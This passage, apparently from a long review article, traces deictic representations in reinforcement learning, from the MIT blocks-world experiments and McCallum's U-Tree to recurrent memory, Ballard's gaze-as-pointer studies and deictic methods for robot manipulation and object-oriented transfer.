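The leaf can store only one value for each action, averaged over both cases. An agent that performs perfectly meets each case once per trial, so the averages are 1.44 for checking and 1.43 for picking up. If the share of covered blocks happens to fall below about 48%, picking up looks better, and the agent stops checking. It then gets stuck trying to lift a covered block until the value of picking up drops sharply, then goes back to checking. Whitehead and Ballard had found a similar oscillation in their row of states.

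A method that averaged the actual returns from complete trials was steadier, but slower, and it also reverted to bad policies occasionally.

### McCallum's successes

McCallum (1995) had already combined attention and short-term memory with better results. *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* introduced Utile Suffix Memory, a predecessor of U-Tree that creates only as much memory as the task needs. An agent using it learned the green-block task with a single marker. But McCallum's agent had actions better suited to the task, similar to the modified set that later helped the MIT agents. A teacher's policy also chose some of the agent's actions during training, so the agent saw useful histories before it could produce them itself.

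U-Tree then learned a harder task, in which a car weaves through traffic on a four-lane highway. The agent could look forward in the left, center or right lane, look backward, or take the deictic action of moving into the lane it was looking at. The task had over 21,000 world states and 2,500 sensor states, and sometimes required a memory of three steps. A fixed window of that length would have produced 2,500³, or more than 15 billion, internal states. U-Tree used 143 and drove better than a policy an expert had written in two hours.

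So agents could learn to direct their attention in the 1990s, even with memory and no fixed view of the scene. But the driving task was easier to learn than the blocks task. McCallum supplied the routine for each look, which followed a lane until it reached a truck or the horizon, and the agent's gaze returned to a standard position after a lane change. The agent also received a reward or penalty at every step based on how well it was driving. U-Tree may also have had the growth problem. According to Finney and colleagues, McCallum stopped training at a fairly arbitrary point and acknowledged that the trees would have kept growing.

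### Naming, attention or the learning method

The 2002 results are weak evidence against deictic naming. With the new pick-up action, the deictic agents kept up with the propositional agent, even though they still represented blocks by their relation to the focus. The learning experiments also used at most three movable blocks. The group had expected the deictic agents to overtake the propositional one as the scene became more crowded, and a scene with one distractor is a poor test of that prediction.

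The comparison also changed both how the agents represented blocks and how much they could see. One agent had names and saw everything, while the others had markers and saw one or two blocks. Finney and colleagues noted that an agent with a marker for every object would in effect have a complete propositional representation. Testing agents with progressively more markers could have separated the effect of naming from the effect of a narrow view, but the group did not do this.

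Learner-controlled attention is a much more likely cause, especially in the form the MIT group chose. Whitehead and Ballard had used separate markers for looking and acting. The group merged them into one focus, hoping to keep the agent's attention on places where it could act. As a result, looking at the wrong place could also spoil the agent's next action.

Finney and colleagues attributed much of the slow learning to combining partial observability with methods that estimate action values directly, without a model of how the world changes. They called this a "seemingly fatal flaw" in the deictic approach. Their suggestions included searching for good policies directly, learning a model that tracks the hidden part of the world, and switching to relational representations. Finney still thought a learner in the real world would need some way to narrow its observations to the task, because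 there would otherwise be too much to represent.

### Better memory since then

Current agents have much better memory than a window of a few steps. A recurrent neural network updates a hidden state with every observation, so it can in principle remember that the red block has moved for as long as the agent needs that fact. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) states that such memory can in principle resolve all forms of partial observability. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical justification for a simple kind of recurrent network, whereas earlier theory had concentrated on mechanisms such as fixed windows.

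Experiments support part of this. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), Tao, Guo and colleagues tested three methods that learn what to remember, over 30 runs each. All three did better than agents without memory and worse than agents that received more information about the state. One task, RockSample, is fairly close to the deictic agent's problem because the agent has to choose which rocks to check with an unreliable sensor and remember what it found.

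Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, weakened the circular link between history and policy by leaving the recurrent part of a network at its random starting values and training only the layers around it. One such network recalled a one-bit cue perfectly after 256 steps, compared with 512 for the trained version. Across 18 settings of a memory benchmark, it averaged 0.464, against 0.458 for the trained network. An agent can therefore have a usable record of its past before it learns anything about which parts matter. The tree-based learners in 2002 had to find those parts one split at a time.

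Some of these tests, including image versions of Minesweeper and Battleship, used a value-based learner. In those two games, each observation gives information about only one grid cell. Value-based learning can therefore work with a very narrow view, so Finney's diagnosis looks too broad on this point.

An agent can only remember what it has looked at, though. In the cue test, the agent sees the cue at the start, whereas the green-block agent has to look at the right block at the right time and then learn that looking there was useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Ni and colleagues that transformers, the networks behind most language models, remember well but fail to assign credit correctly to past actions. Exploration also remains difficult. Tao and colleagues left one maze out of their benchmark as an unsolved challenge, partly because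 its rewards were rare and hard to find. None of these studies reran the green-block task with its original 12 actions, so it is unclear whether better memory would be enough for an agent that keeps losing its place.

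## Later uses in robot manipulation, transfer between tasks and models of human vision

The agents in the MIT experiments saw one or two blocks at a time and often lost track of where they were looking. Human vision has a similar limitation. The eyes see fine detail only in a region one or two degrees across and jump to a new place about three times a second. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) argued that people put this limitation to use, and that gaze works much as Pengi's markers did. Ballard had co-invented the lion algorithm, and the group credited Agre and Chapman with the term "deictic".

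### Gaze as a pointer

A pointer is a stored address that tells a computer program where to find data. Ballard and colleagues illustrated pointers with Pengi's game. Suppose a program keeps the weight, speed and stripes of every bee in memory. It stores the address of one bee's data next to the symbol "the-bee-chasing-me". When a different bee takes the lead in the chase, the program changes that address without moving any of the data.

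In their account of vision, the world serves as the memory and the direction of gaze as the address. Looking at a block makes its color and position available for the current task, and looking at another block changes what the pointer refers to. The hand can use the same pointer, since people usually reach for the point they are looking at. Attention can also pick out an object without an eye movement. If a task needs more pointers than gaze and attention provide, the person has to keep the rest in working memory, the small store of information that people hold in mind for a few seconds.

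Using fewer pointers makes new tasks easier to learn. The group estimated that the number of action sequences a learner might have to search grows as (MV)^s, where M is the number of pointers, V the number of visual and manual routines, and s the number of steps. Their program for the green-block task has seven steps. If there were five routines, two pointers would give 10⁷ (10 million) sequences and three would give 15⁷ (about 171 million). The estimate assumes a blind search, so it probably overstates how much a reinforcement learner would have to search, since it builds on what it has already learned about later steps.

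### Copying a pattern of blocks

To test whether people work this way, the group gave them a copying task. A screen showed a pattern of colored blocks (the model), a supply of loose blocks and a workspace. Participants used a mouse to copy the model as quickly as they could while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The random colors made it hard to remember several blocks as one shape.

Someone who memorized two blocks at a time would have needed four looks at the model. Participants sometimes looked at it as many as 18 times. The group sorted their eye movements into four sequences:

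| Sequence for one block | What the person already remembers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model, pick up, model, drop | Nothing | 3 seconds |
| Pick up, model, drop | Color | 2.5 seconds |
| Model, pick up, drop | Position | 2 seconds |
| Pick up, drop | Color and position | 1.5 seconds |

All seven participants used the slowest sequence most often. They apparently looked once for the color of the next block and again for its position. They rarely worked entirely from memory until the last block or two.

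Ballard and colleagues concluded that holding information in memory takes effort, and that people prefer to look again. If so, people should remember more when looking becomes harder. When the group moved the model and the workspace 70 degrees apart, looks at the model fell from 1.3 to 1.0 per block. When all the blocks were the same color, so that people could remember whole shapes, looks fell to 0.7 per block.

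A further experiment tested what people retain from one look to the next. While a participant's eyes were moving toward the model, the computer sometimes changed the color of a block that the participant had not yet copied. When the changed block was the next one to copy and participants had not yet picked up a match for it, they looked at the model only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual, which suggests that they had not retained the block's color from earlier looks. When they were already holding a match, they looked 129 milliseconds longer than usual. They usually did not notice the change, but found a nearby block in the model that matched the one they were holding and copied that instead. The experiment had only three participants, but its results fit the idea that people keep a color in mind only while they need it.

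### Other reasons to look again

In one of the commentaries published with the article, Sally Bogacz, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, pointed out that the most common sequence took twice as long as working from memory. If looking again simplifies the task, it ought to save time. Bogacz suggested that participants were checking carefully because the task was new to them, and asked to see how their eye movements changed with practice.

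People looked at the model less when the blocks were far apart or all one color, even though the task was no more familiar in those conditions. Novelty may account for some of the looks, but it does not easily explain this difference.

Julie Epelboim, at Stanford, objected that copying a meaningless pattern gives people little to learn, whereas an average three-year-old can put together a simple toy truck without looking back at the picture. Epelboim and colleagues had asked people to tap a sequence of two, four or six targets ten times in a row. With practice people tapped faster and searched the table less, but they still looked at every target just before tapping it, even when they had only two to remember. Epelboim concluded that these looks guided the hand and did little to save memory.

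This result weakens the claim that people look at things to reduce how much they have to remember. It is consistent with the other part of the theory, that the hand moves to where the eyes are looking.

### When a person does the pointing

Most later systems avoided requiring a learner to control its own gaze. In Chapman's Sonja (1990), hand-designed circuitry controlled the markers, as in Pengi, but a person could also give the program instructions while it played a video game. Sonja used its markers to find the things the instructions referred to.

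Polly Pook and Ballard extended this to a physical robot hand in 1994. In their system, called teleassistance, a person made hand signs and the robot carried out a ready-made movement for each one. To open a door, the person pointed at the handle, and the robot reached in that direction until the person made a halt sign. The person then shaped their own hand as if to grasp the handle, and the robot used that kind of grip to take hold and open the door.

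The robot's program had no coordinates for the door. The robot moved relative to the pointing direction and then relative to the palm of the hand, so the same closing movement could grasp a spatula, a mug or a doorknob. Ballard and colleagues reported that the person's signs took up only 22% of the total time, and the robot did the rest by itself. This figure measures how much direction the robot needed, not how reliably it opened the door. The robot didn't learn anything, and the person made all the decisions about what to attend to.

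### Describing a movement by where it ends

Many robots now learn from images of the whole scene, so their policies may depend on where an object appears in the image. A robot that learns this way to put a peg into a hole on the left of a table may fail when the hole is on the right. Such a robot needs training examples for many positions and angles, although the task is the same at all of them.

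*Deictic Image Mapping* (Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri, 2018) represents actions so that the two holes look alike. Each action moves the robot's gripper to a chosen position and angle, then opens or closes it. Separate planning software finds a collision-free path. The agent represents the movement by a small crop of the camera image, centered on the target position and rotated to match the target angle.

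They first tested this on a simulated grid, where the agent had to pick up one disk and put it next to another. A 4 × 4 grid has 16 cells with two possible actions at each, or 32 in total. A standard deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action values with a neural network, needed more training as the grid grew from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5.

In the deictic version, the network receives a crop of the 3 × 3 cells around the target. If the agent is about to put a disk immediately to the left of another, the crop has an empty cell in the center and a disk on its right, wherever the pair is on the grid. What the agent learns from one such crop applies to all the others, which is passive abstraction over positions. On the 5 × 5 grid, the deictic agent on average learned considerably faster than the ordinary DQN over ten runs.

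At every step, the software makes a crop for each possible movement, the network estimates that movement's value, and the robot usually takes the best one. In effect, there is a marker at every target at once, so the agent has no marker to move and can't lose its place in the way that Finney and colleagues described. However, it has to evaluate many more actions. Platt and colleagues cited Whitehead and Ballard as well as the work on human vision. They said that their representation was only loosely related to Ballard's computational architecture and closer to the psychological evidence.

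### Why solving the smaller problem is enough

The crops discard most of the image, so a policy based on them may not be as good as one that uses all of it. Platt and colleagues addressed this concern with a *homomorphism* between *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). An MDP formally describes a task that has the Markov property by specifying its states, actions and rewards, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′.

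A homomorphism maps one MDP to another, usually smaller, one. A function f turns each state s into an abstract state f(s). For each state, a function g_s turns each action a into an abstract action g_s(a). The mapping has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Rewards match:** R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).
- **Transitions match:** the probability of reaching an abstract state in the small MDP equals the total probability of reaching any of the states it stands for in the original.

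Several world states may share an abstract state, as in perceptual aliasing, but only if they behave alike. Balaraman Ravindran showed in a 2004 dissertation that the best possible action values are then the same in the original MDP and the smaller abstract one, so an agent can solve the smaller MDP and use the solution in the original.

In deictic image mapping, the abstract action is the crop and the command to open or close the gripper. The abstract state is the gripper's current condition and a short history of recent abstract actions. Platt and colleagues proved that this mapping is a homomorphism if the crop contains everything that affects the gripper's next condition and the reward depends only on the abstract state and action. The grid task meets the first requirement because whether the gripper picks up a disk depends only on whether there is one at the center of the crop.

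For the values to match exactly, scenes that share an abstract state must also offer the same choice of crops, which may not be true of real tables. For example, two tables might look identical around one cube, while only one of them has a second cube to stack it on. If the agent's recent history were the same on both tables, it would give picking up the first cube the same value. Platt and colleagues acknowledged that the method is not well suited to tasks that depend on something outside the crop, and suggested a crop that covers the surroundings at several resolutions, much as the eye does.

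### From simulation to a physical arm

A harder simulated task was to pick up one block and line it up with another. The gripper could go to any of 841 positions at 16 angles and either pick up or place a block, which gives 26,912 actions. Training went through eight stages, starting with disks and 100 actions. The ordinary DQN was earning almost no reward by the fourth stage, so the group stopped training it. The deictic agent did well in all eight stages, and its training took about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

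The deictic agent also had advantages that the DQN lacked, including a more selective way of reusing past experience, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the crops. The agent could not learn the fifth stage of training, which had about 1,200 actions, without the earlier stages.

Platt and colleagues then trained agents in simulation for five tasks and ran the policies on a physical arm with a two-fingered gripper and a depth camera.

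| Task | Success rate | Average number of actions | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put three cubes in a row | 94% | 7.8 | 50 |
| Stack three cubes | 90% | 4.7 | 50 |
| Stack four cubes | 84% | 6.9 | 50 |
| Stack one rectangular block on another | 80% | N/A | 83 |
| Put a cube in a mug | 94% | 2.7 | 50 |

Stacking three cubes takes at least four actions and stacking four takes at least six, so the robot wasted few movements on these tasks. The mug task used eight mugs that were not among the six used in training. In the tasks with three or four cubes, the experimenters turned the cubes to a fixed angle by hand, but the rectangular blocks could lie at any angle. The group ran only the deictic method on the arm, so the results show that policies based on crops can work with real objects, but not how other methods would have done.

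### Pushing a box toward a wall

Platt's agents applied what they learned in one position to others. Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to transfer what they learned between tasks, including tasks with different numbers of objects. They built on object-oriented reinforcement learning, which describes a world as objects of various classes, such as taxis, passengers and walls. The agent learns rules for how its actions change these objects. It can then treat every wall alike, instead of learning separately about each square next to a wall.

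An earlier version of this approach used facts about classes, such as whether any box is touching any wall. This fails, for example, in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a person pushes boxes around a grid. The person can push one box at a time, but not into a wall or another box.

Suppose the person is immediately west of a box and tries to walk east. If there is a wall on the box's east side, neither the person nor the box moves. Now suppose the space east of this box is clear, but a different box has a wall on its east side. This time the first box moves. The facts about classes are the same in both cases, because the person is west of a box and a box is west of a wall. No rule based on those facts alone can predict both outcomes.

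A deictic rule describes everything in relation to one particular object. Under the rule for a box, *this* box moves east if the person is immediately west of it and walks east, and nothing is blocking its east side. The rule no longer has to mention the other box. The rule for the person can likewise refer to the box next to them and whatever is on that box's far side.

The central object is whichever object the rule is about, whereas in Agre's scheme it has to be the agent. The method also gives the agent the complete state of the world and the class of every object, so the agent doesn't have to choose what to look at.

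Marom and Rosman proved bounds on how much experience the agent needs to learn the rules. Such bounds do not have to grow with the size of the board, because a box has the same number of possible surroundings on any board. Each of the four squares around it can be empty or contain a wall, another box or the person. Since there is only one person, this gives 3⁴ + 4 × 3³ = 189 possible surroundings. By contrast, a 10 × 10 board with one person and three identical boxes has about 15.7 million arrangements, even without inner walls.

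They also tested *zero-shot transfer*, in which the agent uses what it has learned in a new task without further training. In Taxi, a simulated task of picking up and delivering passengers, the learned rules carried over to different numbers of passengers. In Sokoban, they carried over to a larger grid. The rules describe how the world works, so the agent still has to plan a solution to each new puzzle.

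NIPS (2018), which accepted the work, published three reviews of it. One reviewer was impressed by the Sokoban result but noted that the experiments did not show how well the agent performed when it planned with the transferred rules. Another saw the framework as a useful middle ground between facts about classes, which work poorly when the number of objects changes, and fully relational rules, which are harder to learn. But this reviewer expected little practical effect, because such methods need a lot of prior knowledge about the task and fail badly when that knowledge is wrong. The third thought the framework was too similar to existing relational methods. Marom and Rosman (2024) continued the work on transferable rules in *Transferable dynamics models for efficient object-oriented reinforcement learning*.

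*Relevance-Guided Modeling of Object Dynamics for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a learner that works out for itself what the objects are, then describes each pair by their relative position, velocity and acceleration, and by whether they are touching. On Atari games and simulated physics tasks, this learner needed less experience and computation than deep reinforcement learning methods.

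Like deictic representation, this describes objects by their relations, but it assumes that objects affect each other only on contact. Pengi kicks an ice cube because there is a clear line between the cube and a distant bee. A learner that considers only contacts would have to predict the cube's slide all the way to the bee before it could assign any value to the kick.
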